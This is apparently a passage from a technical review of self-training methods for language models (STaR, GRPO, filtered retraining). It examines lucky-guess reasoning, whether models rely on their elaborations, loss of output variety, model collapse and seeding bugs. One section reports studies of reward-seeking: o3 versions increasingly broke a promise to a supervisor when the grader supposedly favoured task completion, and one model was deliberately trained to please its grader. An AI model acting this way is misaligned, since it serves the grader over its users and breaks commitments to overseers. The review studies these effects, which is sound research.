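The correctness filter checks only the answer that follows an elaboration, so it also keeps elaborations that had no effect on the answer. Passing the filter is therefore weaker evidence than a gain in accuracy, which shows that the elaboration changed the prediction but not which part of it was responsible.

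### Right answers after bad elaborations

The simplest case is a lucky guess. Asked whether 91 is prime, a model writes that the digits add up to 10, which is even, so 91 is not prime. The answer is right, because 91 is 7 × 13, but the same argument would rule out 37, which is prime.

A text can also just state the answer, like the ChainRuler oracle that repeated "Jill is guilty" four times. Or it can contain errors that cancel out. For example, a model adding 47 and 38 might add 7 and 8 to get 15, write down the 5, forget to carry the 1, and then miscalculate 4 plus 3 as 8, which gives the correct answer, 85.

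The model may write a justification after it has in effect settled on the answer. Suppose it gives "fleas" a probability of 0.95 as soon as it reads a question about what makes dogs itch, then writes that dogs get fleas, which make them itch. The sentence is true, but deleting it would not change the answer. Hints encourage this because they give the model the answer before it starts writing.

The correctness filter keeps all four texts. Selection by gain, the rule Betz and colleagues proposed, rejects the one about fleas because a baseline of 0.95 leaves almost nothing to gain. It also rejects a text that leaves five options equally likely, even if the answer sampled afterwards happens to be right. But it keeps the faulty addition, the bare statement of the answer, and the argument about 91, where the guess is inside the text. It is therefore better than a correctness filter at removing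 text that barely affects accuracy, but no better at removing text that gives the answer away.

### How many guesses pass

If a model guesses blindly among five options, one bad elaboration in five passes a correctness filter. With two options, half of them pass. The damage to the training set depends on what share of the elaborations are sound. The table assumes that 30% are sound and always lead to the right answer, and that the other 70% end in blind guesses.

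| Possible answers | Bad elaborations that pass | Bad share of the training set | Chance that at least one of eight bad attempts passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 54% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The last column shows a risk of repeated sampling. When the model cannot reason about a multiple-choice problem at all, at least one of eight attempts will usually pass the filter by chance, and every trace that passes will contain bad reasoning.

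Guesses are often more accurate than chance. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple rules, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, score about 30% on CommonsenseQA, where random guessing would score 20%. At that rate, the share of bad reasoning in the example's training set rises from 32% to 41%. On addition, by contrast, they found that faulty working nearly always led to a wrong sum. They list yes-or-no questions as a limitation of STaR and describe filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

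### STaR's catalogue of bad reasoning

Zelikman and colleagues published examples of CommonsenseQA elaborations that they considered poor, even though each led to the reference answer. The table gives one shortened example of each kind.

| Fault | Question | Elaboration and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | What might someone get from learning about science? | Learning about science would increase knowledge, so "increased knowledge" |
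| Assumes the answer | A singer's foot caught on a wire, and he had a small what? | It must be something that would make the singer stumble, so "stumble" |
| Gives no argument | Where can one gain knowledge, other than from school or text? | It must be a place where one can do that, so "meeting" |
| Asserts a fact about the particular case | What might happen to a bottle that someone hits? | The bottle is broken, so "breaking" |
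| Makes a true but irrelevant point | A squirrel ran up to its home. Where is the small dog likely to be barking? | Squirrels are not small dogs, so "tree" |
| Follows the hint, not the argument | Where was Billy waiting for his wife to arrive from France? | People can wait for flights at an airport, so "train station" |

They describe the restated question as a key failure and the missing argument as rare, but give no counts. The Billy example comes from runs in which some training texts still contained the hint. The model apparently learned that the marked option is always right, whichever option the elaboration supports.

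Whether STaR makes such faults less common is harder to establish. Zelikman and colleagues took 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both with worked examples in the prompt before training and after STaR without hints. Twenty crowdworkers each saw ten of these questions and ranked three explanations for each by how well they justified the answer. The explanations, shown in random order, came from the model before training, the model after training, and a person. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the untrained model's (p = 0.039), and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one (p < 0.001).

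The improvement over the untrained model is plausible. In one example, the untrained model wrote that the king's castle is a place where he feels safe, while the trained model made the general point that castles are places where kings feel safe. But the evidence is thin. It consists of 200 rankings from 20 workers, who judged how convincing an explanation was, not whether the model had used it. The study also left out every question that either model got wrong.

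The comparison with people is weak evidence about the model because the human explanations came from an earlier crowdsourced dataset of poor quality. Some entries only repeat the answer, and at least one is gibberish. Zelikman and colleagues reject the idea that STaR had reached human level.

Some of the trained model's explanations are also plainly bad. One worked example in the prompt contains the explanation that someone who feels bitter towards a spouse is likely to want a divorce. The trained model applied the same pattern to unrelated questions where it didn't fit. When asked what happens in a museum with narrow halls, it wrote that someone who feels cramped is likely to want to go somewhere else, and answered "crowding".

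### Reasoning that the model does not need

More recent research directly measures whether a model depends on what it writes. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models using GRPO with a reward for correct answers and tracked two measures during training.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) depends on how early the model's final answer becomes predictable. The program cuts the elaboration off after each of its T tokens and makes the model answer at once. If pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens, then

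CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities. It is the average of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from the midpoint between them, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.2 for the first half of the elaboration and 0.9 from then on. The divergence between the two is about 0.28 using natural logarithms, so CIR is 0.14. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is zero, and the elaboration was unnecessary.

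Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether the text makes sense on its own. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears word for word and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with and once without the question. SR is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A text can pass with steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

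The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and calculations. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. Values that started low rarely recovered. In the most extreme case, a Llama 3.2 3B model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

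To find out whether the reasoning had helped, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained more copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copies that reasoned finished about 5 points behind those that answered directly. On the other tasks, they finished 18 points ahead. This control is the most useful part of the study because it shows that low CIR reflects a real lack of benefit rather than a quirk of the measure.

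As one of two remedies, they fine-tuned the model on a few explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini before starting reinforcement learning on eight tasks with values close to zero. Without this step, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 explanations, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. Accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of explanations. However, the explanations come from a stronger model, so this is no longer bootstrapping.

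The other remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its elaboration, so the researchers also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question. The improvement remained. They do not report a similar check for CIR, which a model can raise by getting worse at answering without an elaboration.

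A developer who filters and fine-tunes could use both measures as extra conditions for keeping a text. Selection by gain already includes part of CIR, because the no-elaboration baseline is the same as cutting the text off before its first token.

### The case for rewarding right answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach a more favorable conclusion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they argue that rewarding right answers also improves the reasoning, as long as sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does.

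Let s be the share of elaborations that are sound, α the chance that a sound one leads to the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation σ. For a large group, the average training weights are

sound: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

flawed: −s(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more common. With s at 0.3, α at 0.9 and β at 0.2, the weights are about +1.00 and −0.43.

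The same condition is enough for filtered retraining to work. In this example, 41% of elaborations lead to the right answer. Of those, 66% are sound, compared with 30% of all elaborations, so a correctness filter helps even when it keeps many guesses.

The argument is weak because it relies on averages. A flawed elaboration that happens to reach the right answer gets a weight of +1.20, the same as a sound one that reaches it. Flawed elaborations also vary in accuracy. If one kind of shortcut leads to the right answer 95% of the time and sound reasoning only 90%, selection favors the shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning.

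Their experiments compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Earlier research had found that untrained models catch up with trained ones in pass@k when k is large, which suggested that training adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's successes were accidental. This is quite possible at large k, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed blindly 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once.

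The researchers therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge each elaboration several times, and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. By this measure, the trained model outperformed the untrained one on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 1,024. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the untrained model soon finds correct solutions. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

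They also repeated the training and tracked the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning. This share rose slowly from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. So even the favorable study found that accuracy overstates the quality of the reasoning.

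The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wen and colleagues asked whether the steps were valid, while Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues asked whether the model needed them. They also used different tasks. AIME problems are hard to solve without intermediate steps, but many of the ReasoningGym puzzles evidently are not. When Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained on the hardest level of MATH, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. The most likely explanation is that selecting traces by their answers improves reasoning on tasks the model cannot solve without it, and lets reasoning get worse on tasks the model can solve directly. A developer could find out which kind a task is through a trial run in which the model answers directly.

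### Tests for individual elaborations

No single test covers both validity and reliance, so developers need to know what each one misses.

Giving the elaboration to a second model, as SR does, shows whether the text contains the information needed for the answer. The second model must also try the question without the elaboration, because a strong model may already know the answer or fill in missing steps. This test cannot show that the first model used the elaboration. An elaboration whose errors cancel out can also pass if the second model follows the same faulty steps.

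Cutting or altering steps tests whether the model relies on them. In the addition example, a developer could change the 5 in the units column to a 6 and see whether the answer changes from 85 to 86. If it does, the model is using its working, but the working may still be wrong. If it does not, the model may have ignored the step, corrected the mistake, or found the same information elsewhere in the text. CIR also gives a low score to an elaboration that solves the problem in its first few lines and then checks the result for a page, even if those first lines were essential.

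Comparing an elaboration with a bare statement of the answer helps show whether its gain comes from reasoning. Suppose the reference answer has a probability of 0.25 after the problem alone, 0.93 after "The answer is guilty" and 0.92 after a full elaboration. The elaboration's score is then no evidence of reasoning, because simply stating the answer works as well. Deleting every mention of the answer and scoring the text again is more informative. If the probability drops to 0.27, the elaboration only announced the answer, but if it stays at 0.80, the steps contribute something. However, deletion misses paraphrases of the answer and texts that rule out all the other options, and it can break a sound proof whose last step is the answer. Even a high score after deletion may come from related words instead of the argument.

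Of these tests, only grading the steps examines validity, and there is good evidence that it improves training. On PrOntoQA, fine-tuning worked when it used traces certified by a logical checker, but not when it used all traces with right answers. Outside formal logic, the grader is usually another model. Suppose 30% of the elaborations with right answers are flawed, and the grader misjudges 10% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. Grading then reduces the flawed share of the elaborations kept from 30% to about 5%, but also discards 10% of the sound ones.

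That calculation assumes the grader's mistakes are random. If the grader tends to accept confident, well-organized nonsense, more of it will pass each time the model trains on the accepted traces. Grading also misses justifications written after the answer was settled, since every step in them may be true.

A sensible approach is to grade the steps of an elaboration and also require that it still raise accuracy after the answer is deleted from it. Grading catches bad arguments and errors that cancel out, while the second check filters out text that is true but doesn't improve accuracy.

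### What selection by score teaches beyond the task

Selection also changes traits that nobody scores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Its selection term is

change in the average of a trait = Cov(w, z) / (average of w)

where z measures the trait in each text, w is how strongly training copies that text, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two rise together. They tested the equation on models trained with GRPO, and its estimates closely tracked the observed changes.

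With a correctness filter, w is 1 for a text that passes and 0 for one that fails. Suppose 30% of elaborations have an overconfident tone, and 60% of these pass, compared with 50% of the rest. The covariance is 0.021 and the average pass rate is 0.53. Dividing the first by the second gives an increase of 4 percentage points, so 34% of the training set is overconfident. This can happen even if the tone didn't help the model reach correct answers. The tone might be more common on easy problems, which make up more of the training set because their elaborations pass more often. GRPO is less exposed to this effect because it compares answers to the same problem.

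The most worrying trait of this kind is reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. In ordinary training, what the grader rewards is usually also what users and developers want, so behavior alone does not show which one the model is following. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents claiming the reverse.

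Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although completing the task meant breaking the promise. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly wanted completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly wanted honesty |
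|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A test with neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, showed the same trend. Across 14 sets of tasks, the late version of the model followed the grader's preference more often than the early version did, while choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the late version was just better at absorbing information from documents.

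All the evidence of growth over time comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The effect may depend on the model or the training. The method could also explain the failure, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively and warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

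Training runs might differ partly because some are more varied than others. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model, suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, while a trick that works in one is useless in the next. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments of this kind.

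These results only partly apply to filtered retraining. The Price equation covers any selection by score, but STaR discards failures without penalizing them, restarts from the original model, and typically trains on one kind of question with fixed answers. The model therefore has fewer opportunities to learn about graders and less reward for doing so. The clearest opportunity is a faulty reference answer, as in the example of Billy's train station, where a model scores better by predicting the dataset's answer than by thinking about the question.

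Filtered fine-tuning can train a model to please its grader. To validate their method, Højmark and colleagues built such a model using a process similar to STaR's use of hints. They instructed gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow the grader's preferences and kept the attempts that did so. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning to match, and fine-tuned it on the result. On short programming tasks, swapping the supposed preferences of the grader and users shifted the share of programs in a given style by 81 percentage points toward the grader's preference.

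In that case the researchers selected for the trait on purpose, so the experiment does not show that a correctness filter alone would produce it. Nobody appears to have measured reward-seeking over successive rounds of STaR. The more immediate risk is in pipelines like DeepSeek-R1's, which fine-tune a fresh model on the filtered output of one trained by reinforcement learning. If that output contains reasoning about graders, a filter that checks only the answers will leave it in the new model's training data.

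## Drift, loss of variety and overfitting across rounds

Each round trains the model on text generated in the previous round, so a pattern that passes the filter once can become more common. Task accuracy may keep rising meanwhile. At least four changes can occur, often together, and each needs its own measurement.

| Change | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Elaborations change in length, wording or content in ways the selection rule did not ask for | Compare new samples with samples from the first round |
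| Loss of variety | The model finds fewer different solutions to the same problem | Count distinct correct solutions, and measure pass@k at large k |
| Overfitting | The model improves on the training problems but not on new ones | Compare accuracy on training and held-out problems |
| General degradation | The model gets worse at language or at other tasks | Measure perplexity on text written by people, and test other subjects |

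### Drift and overfitting in STaR

Worked examples in the sampling prompt greatly reduce drift, but Zelikman and colleagues found that dropping them after the first round made little difference to final performance. They suggest keeping the examples when a consistent style matters, such as when people will read the explanations, and dropping them when speed matters more.

They counted calculation steps on GSM8K but did not measure drift in wording. In every round, the model used the same number of steps as the human solution for roughly 53% to 57% of problems. When the numbers differed, the model usually took fewer steps, sometimes because it skipped some and sometimes because it found a shorter solution.

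Their clearest case of overfitting came when they trained too long in the first round of addition without hints, and the model overfitted to one-digit sums. Overall accuracy can hide this. If a test is split equally among sums of five different lengths, a model that solves only the one-digit sums still scores 20%, so developers should report accuracy separately for each level of difficulty.

### Self-improvement reversal

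In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) tested whether rising accuracy hides losses elsewhere. They first fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the solutions in each dataset. In each later round, they sampled 50 solutions per problem from the latest model and used them to train it further. One version trained only on correct solutions, another used DPO on pairs of correct and wrong solutions, and a third alternated between the two.

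The table shows the best accuracy in any round for Mistral 7B, the model they examined most closely.

| Dataset | After the first fine-tuning | Correct solutions only | DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| GSM8K | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| MATH | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| MBPP | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

Accuracy leveled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. Meanwhile, variety declined under all three methods, among both correct and wrong solutions. Wu and colleagues measured variety by counting distinct word sequences, comparing the meanings of solutions, and counting distinct equations. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than training on correct solutions alone.

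The first model also got up to 64 attempts at each test problem that it had missed and a later model had solved. It solved nearly all of them, so the later rounds had mostly made the model better at choosing answers it could already produce. This evidence is weak on CommonsenseQA, where 64 random guesses among five options would almost certainly include the right one, but stronger on the mathematics and programming sets.

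To test transfer, Wu and colleagues trained models on GSM8K and tested them on the algebra problems in MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell over the rounds when training included fine-tuning on correct solutions, either alone or alternating with DPO, and rose with DPO alone. But the gap between easy and hard problems widened under all three methods, and they conclude that DPO's improvement came at the expense of harder problems.

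Their measure does not quite prove this. It divides the difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels by accuracy on the easiest. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on easy problems and from 10% to 12% on hard ones, the measure rises from 0.75 to 0.80 even though the model improved on both. Developers should look directly at accuracy on the hard problems.

### How pass@k can fall while accuracy rises

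Pass@1 is average accuracy over single attempts, while pass@k at large k shows how many problems a model can solve at all. If c of n samples for a problem are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C again counts combinations. With two correct samples out of ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves them in 95% and 0.1% of attempts. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%, because the model now almost never solves the harder problem.

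Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after online reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, an original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

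In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 on the same problems fell. A harder test set therefore cannot explain the drop.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the untrained models were just guessing. They read every reasoning trace that led to a right answer on the hardest GSM8K problems the models could solve. The untrained model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems, the counts were five of six and four of six. The samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the result.

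Several obvious remedies did little:

- Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the untrained model still won at large k.
- A penalty for moving away from the original model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.
- Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the untrained model's recovered only part of the loss.

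Distillation was different. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its untrained version at every number of attempts.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Yue and colleagues conclude that current training on right answers makes models more reliable without adding new reasoning. Chaudhry's experiment supports this conclusion, since the untrained model solved 98% of the test problems when it had 64 attempts at each. Wen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by counting only attempts with valid reasoning.

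*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also disputes the conclusion, arguing that training on sub-tasks a model can already solve lets it build long chains of reasoning that it could not produce before. This is plausible because small gains in reliability at each familiar step multiply over a long chain. If a model gets each of ten independent steps right 30% of the time, it completes the whole chain about six times in a million. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, it completes the chain about 35% of the time, so it can solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

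The disagreement is therefore partly about how to distinguish an ability the model rarely shows from one it lacks. In STaR's addition experiments, GPT-J went on to solve longer sums than it had trained on, which fits the step-by-step account.

Problems the model never solves are harder to explain this way. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that a model cannot learn from them through ordinary training on right answers, and proposes using a curriculum to make them solvable.

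Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual token choices behind the improvement from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They then built a hybrid that samples from the base model but uses the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagree about the most probable next token.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
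|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model, yet it got nearly all of the improvement in pass@1. With 256 attempts, it also solved more problems than the trained model, but its lead over the untrained model could be due to chance.

This result weakens one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They inferred that the untrained model could have written the trained model's responses because it assigned them a high average probability per token. But an average over thousands of tokens can hide a few decisive choices that the untrained model would rarely make.

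Those choices are hard to imitate with simple rules. Forcing the untrained model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, gave about a third of the improvement. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions cut its accuracy by more than half.

Zhang and colleagues graded only the final answers, so lucky guesses inflate all the pass@256 scores.

Early rounds of the retraining loop most likely mainly teach the model to reliably solve problems it already solved occasionally. Later rounds may extend what the model can do when hard problems are made of steps it practices on easier ones. These experiments mostly used small models and fairly short training, so they don't establish a limit on what longer training can achieve.

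### Where variety is lost

Loss of variety also has causes other than online reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety at each stage of training for three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and calculated the average distance between the vectors. The table shows changes as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

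| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93 |

The Think version lost most of its variety when it learned from 2.3 million reasoning traces written by just two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, and further fine-tuning on a broader mix of text restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. RL-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of its variety.

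RL-Zero also improved less. Its variants solved 49% to 61% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model. The fine-tuning data came from other models, so these percentages do not apply to a model that trains on its own text. The results still suggest that developers should check variety after every round of fine-tuning, especially when all the training text comes from one source.

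Some of the measured loss of variety is just the removal of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the decline remained on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only 38% on MBPP, a test of basic Python programming. Counting distinct word sequences can also give the wrong impression of variety. On creative writing, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

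Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trace part of the loss to "forks in the road", points where a solution takes one of several reasonable paths and the text gives no reason for the choice. A model that trains on such text becomes confident in one path without learning when that path is right.

They tested this with puzzles in which a model must find a path through a branching graph. When the training solutions ran from start to target, the model had to choose a branch blindly. Pass@1 rose throughout training, but pass@k at large k rose and then fell. When the solutions ran backwards from the target, the model didn't have to choose blindly, and both metrics stayed near 100%.

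The same thing happened with ordinary mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned models on GSM8K problems, with half the solutions in words and half in Python code. Pass@k at large k eventually fell sharply when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but only a little when each came with both. The overall mix was the same, so the difference came from giving the model alternatives for each problem. The researchers also recovered part of the lost coverage without retraining by making the model vary its first few tokens, which suggests that training had suppressed the other solutions without erasing them.

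Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, offer a mathematical explanation for why methods differ. Let pₐ and p_b be the probabilities of two correct solutions, and ρ the total probability of all correct solutions. In their model of STaR,

rate of change of ln(pₐ / p_b) = (pₐ − p_b) / ρ

so the more common solution keeps pulling ahead until it is the only one left. For GRPO the rate is zero, which leaves the balance to chance. DPO pushes the two probabilities towards each other. This fits the slightly greater variety that Wu and colleagues found with DPO.

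How much variety STaR should lose depends on how the training update works. If each round fitted the ideal weights exactly, two solutions that always led to the right answer would keep their relative probabilities. STaR's actual procedure reduces variety more than this, because it generates only the most likely solution and never trains on the alternatives.

Chance also reduces variety. If a model is equally likely to write two solutions and training keeps four samples, one solution will be missing 12.5% of the time. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar recommend penalizing similarity among correct solutions in the training objective. This targets useful variety better than encouraging randomness, which also preserves wrong answers.

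### Model collapse

Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when successive generations of models train on text from earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes three sources of error: a finite sample misses rare text, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best fit. In the simplest theoretical case, where each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the model eventually produces only one outcome.

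Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, observed the early part of this process in models with about 125 million parameters. For ten rounds, they had the models continue passages from Wikipedia and trained them on the result. A single model did well for the first few rounds, but its perplexity on real text then rose quickly. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round helped. Dividing the data among four models and pooling their output helped more and gave the best average performance over the ten rounds.

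The standard result does not transfer directly to a loop like STaR, because each round uses information that the model did not produce. People wrote the problems and reference answers, which stay the same in every round, and the correctness filter uses those answers to remove many of the model's mistakes. STaR ran for 36 rounds on GSM8K without collapsing, and ReST-EM caused no major loss on BIG-Bench Hard, though it ran for only a few rounds.

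However, the filter protects only what affects the answer. If a phrase or a rare method makes no difference to correctness, the filter doesn't select for or against it, so it can disappear by chance, as in ordinary model collapse. The filter also doesn't guarantee that the text makes sense. At higher sampling temperatures, STaR produced correct answers to addition problems with meaningless working.

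Keeping older data is another possible protection. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) summarizes earlier theoretical work, which found that errors stay bounded if real data remain in the training set. This supports keeping human-written solutions alongside the model's own. It gives weaker support for keeping the model's output from early rounds, which may contain bad reasoning that passed the filter. V-STaR kept both kinds of data, but its experiments did not test the effect of doing so.

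### Replayed random seeds

Some of the fastest losses of variety came from how software handled random seeds. A random seed is a number that determines a program's sequence of random draws, and researchers often fix it so that others can repeat an experiment. Liu and Han found that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, gives every prompt in a batch the same draws when the batch has a single seed.

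To sample a token, vLLM makes a random draw for each entry in the vocabulary and picks the one with the highest ratio of probability to draw. A token with a probability of 0.2 should be picked about a fifth of the time, but if its draw is very small, say 0.05, its chance rises to about 82%. When all the prompts share that draw, the same token appears at the same position in many unrelated texts. Training on these texts makes the token more probable, and if the next round reuses the seed, it is picked even more often.

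Liu and Han had models continue Wikipedia passages over three rounds of retraining to test four ways of setting seeds. The table shows the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique, before training and after the third round.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole batch, reused every round | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| One for the whole batch, new every round | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
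| One per prompt, reused every round | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| One per prompt, new every round | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

The rapid loss occurred only when prompts shared a seed and every round reused it. In both models, a single phrase ended up in at least 99% of the texts. After a switch to separate seeds, 46% of the smaller model's new texts still contained the phrase. Phrases also spread in longer runs that used a new shared seed each round, with one reaching 15% of one model's texts and another reaching 30% of a second model's.

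Models degraded even though each round restarted from the original model, and using separate seeds did not stop every kind of degradation. Five of eight models still drifted slowly, and three became incoherent within three rounds. One of these three produced long strings of symbols while its count of unique sequences stayed near the maximum, so gibberish can also score high on variety.

Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in one published study of model collapse. In the data that study released for one round, three quarters of the texts were copies that occurred 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han did not check how many other studies have the problem or test a loop with reference answers. STaR's original procedure uses no random draws, so it is not affected. Two models sampled at a temperature of 0.7, the setting ReST-EM used, showed no rapid loss of variety. The risk is greater for loops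 that sample at a temperature of 1 or higher, because a correctness filter would not remove a harmless repeated phrase.

### Checks for every round

Contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, can make any of these measurements look better than it should. This loop is particularly vulnerable because the correctness filter keeps weak justifications of remembered answers. Karouzos and colleagues searched for runs of 13 words or word pieces shared by the training and test data, and found overlaps of 7% to 30% in six of their 15 test sets. This search misses paraphrases, so developers should also test on problems published after the model's training data was collected.

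| Measure | Warning sign | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training and held-out problems, by difficulty | Only training accuracy rises | Stop sooner, or add problems | Indirect: a second round of ReST-EM hurt on APPS but helped on the larger MATH set |
| Pass@1 and pass@k | Pass@1 rises while pass@k falls | Train on several kinds of solution to each problem | Controlled test on GSM8K by Nguyen and colleagues |
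| Distinct solutions among correct samples | The number falls | Add text from more sources | Partial recovery in Olmo 3, though other things also changed |
| Length of elaborations | They shrink or grow without better accuracy | Change the score before adding a length penalty | Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw no shrinkage on MATH when they scored by plain probability |
| Similarity to the worked examples | Style or content drifts in an unwanted direction | Put the examples back in the sampling prompt | Zelikman and colleagues observed this but gave no figures |
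| Phrases shared by unrelated problems | One phrase spreads | Give every prompt its own seed | Strong for ordinary text, untested with a correctness filter |
| Accuracy on a different dataset | It falls | Restart from the original model | Better HumanEval scores with ReST-EM |
| Perplexity on human-written text | It rises | Mix in human-written text | Tests on small models by Hodel and West |
| Overlap between training and test problems | Long runs of identical words | Remove the matches before training | A precaution that Zhang and colleagues took with AIME problems |

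The prompt, temperature, length limit and number of samples should stay the same from round to round. Even then, small changes in score may be noise. Across repeated runs, Zhang and colleagues' untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored from 8.2% to 10.3% on the same 120 problems. If the loop already draws many samples per training problem, pass@k on those problems requires no extra sampling, but the held-out problems need samples of their own. Developers should use one held-out set to choose the best round and a second set, used only once, to report the result.
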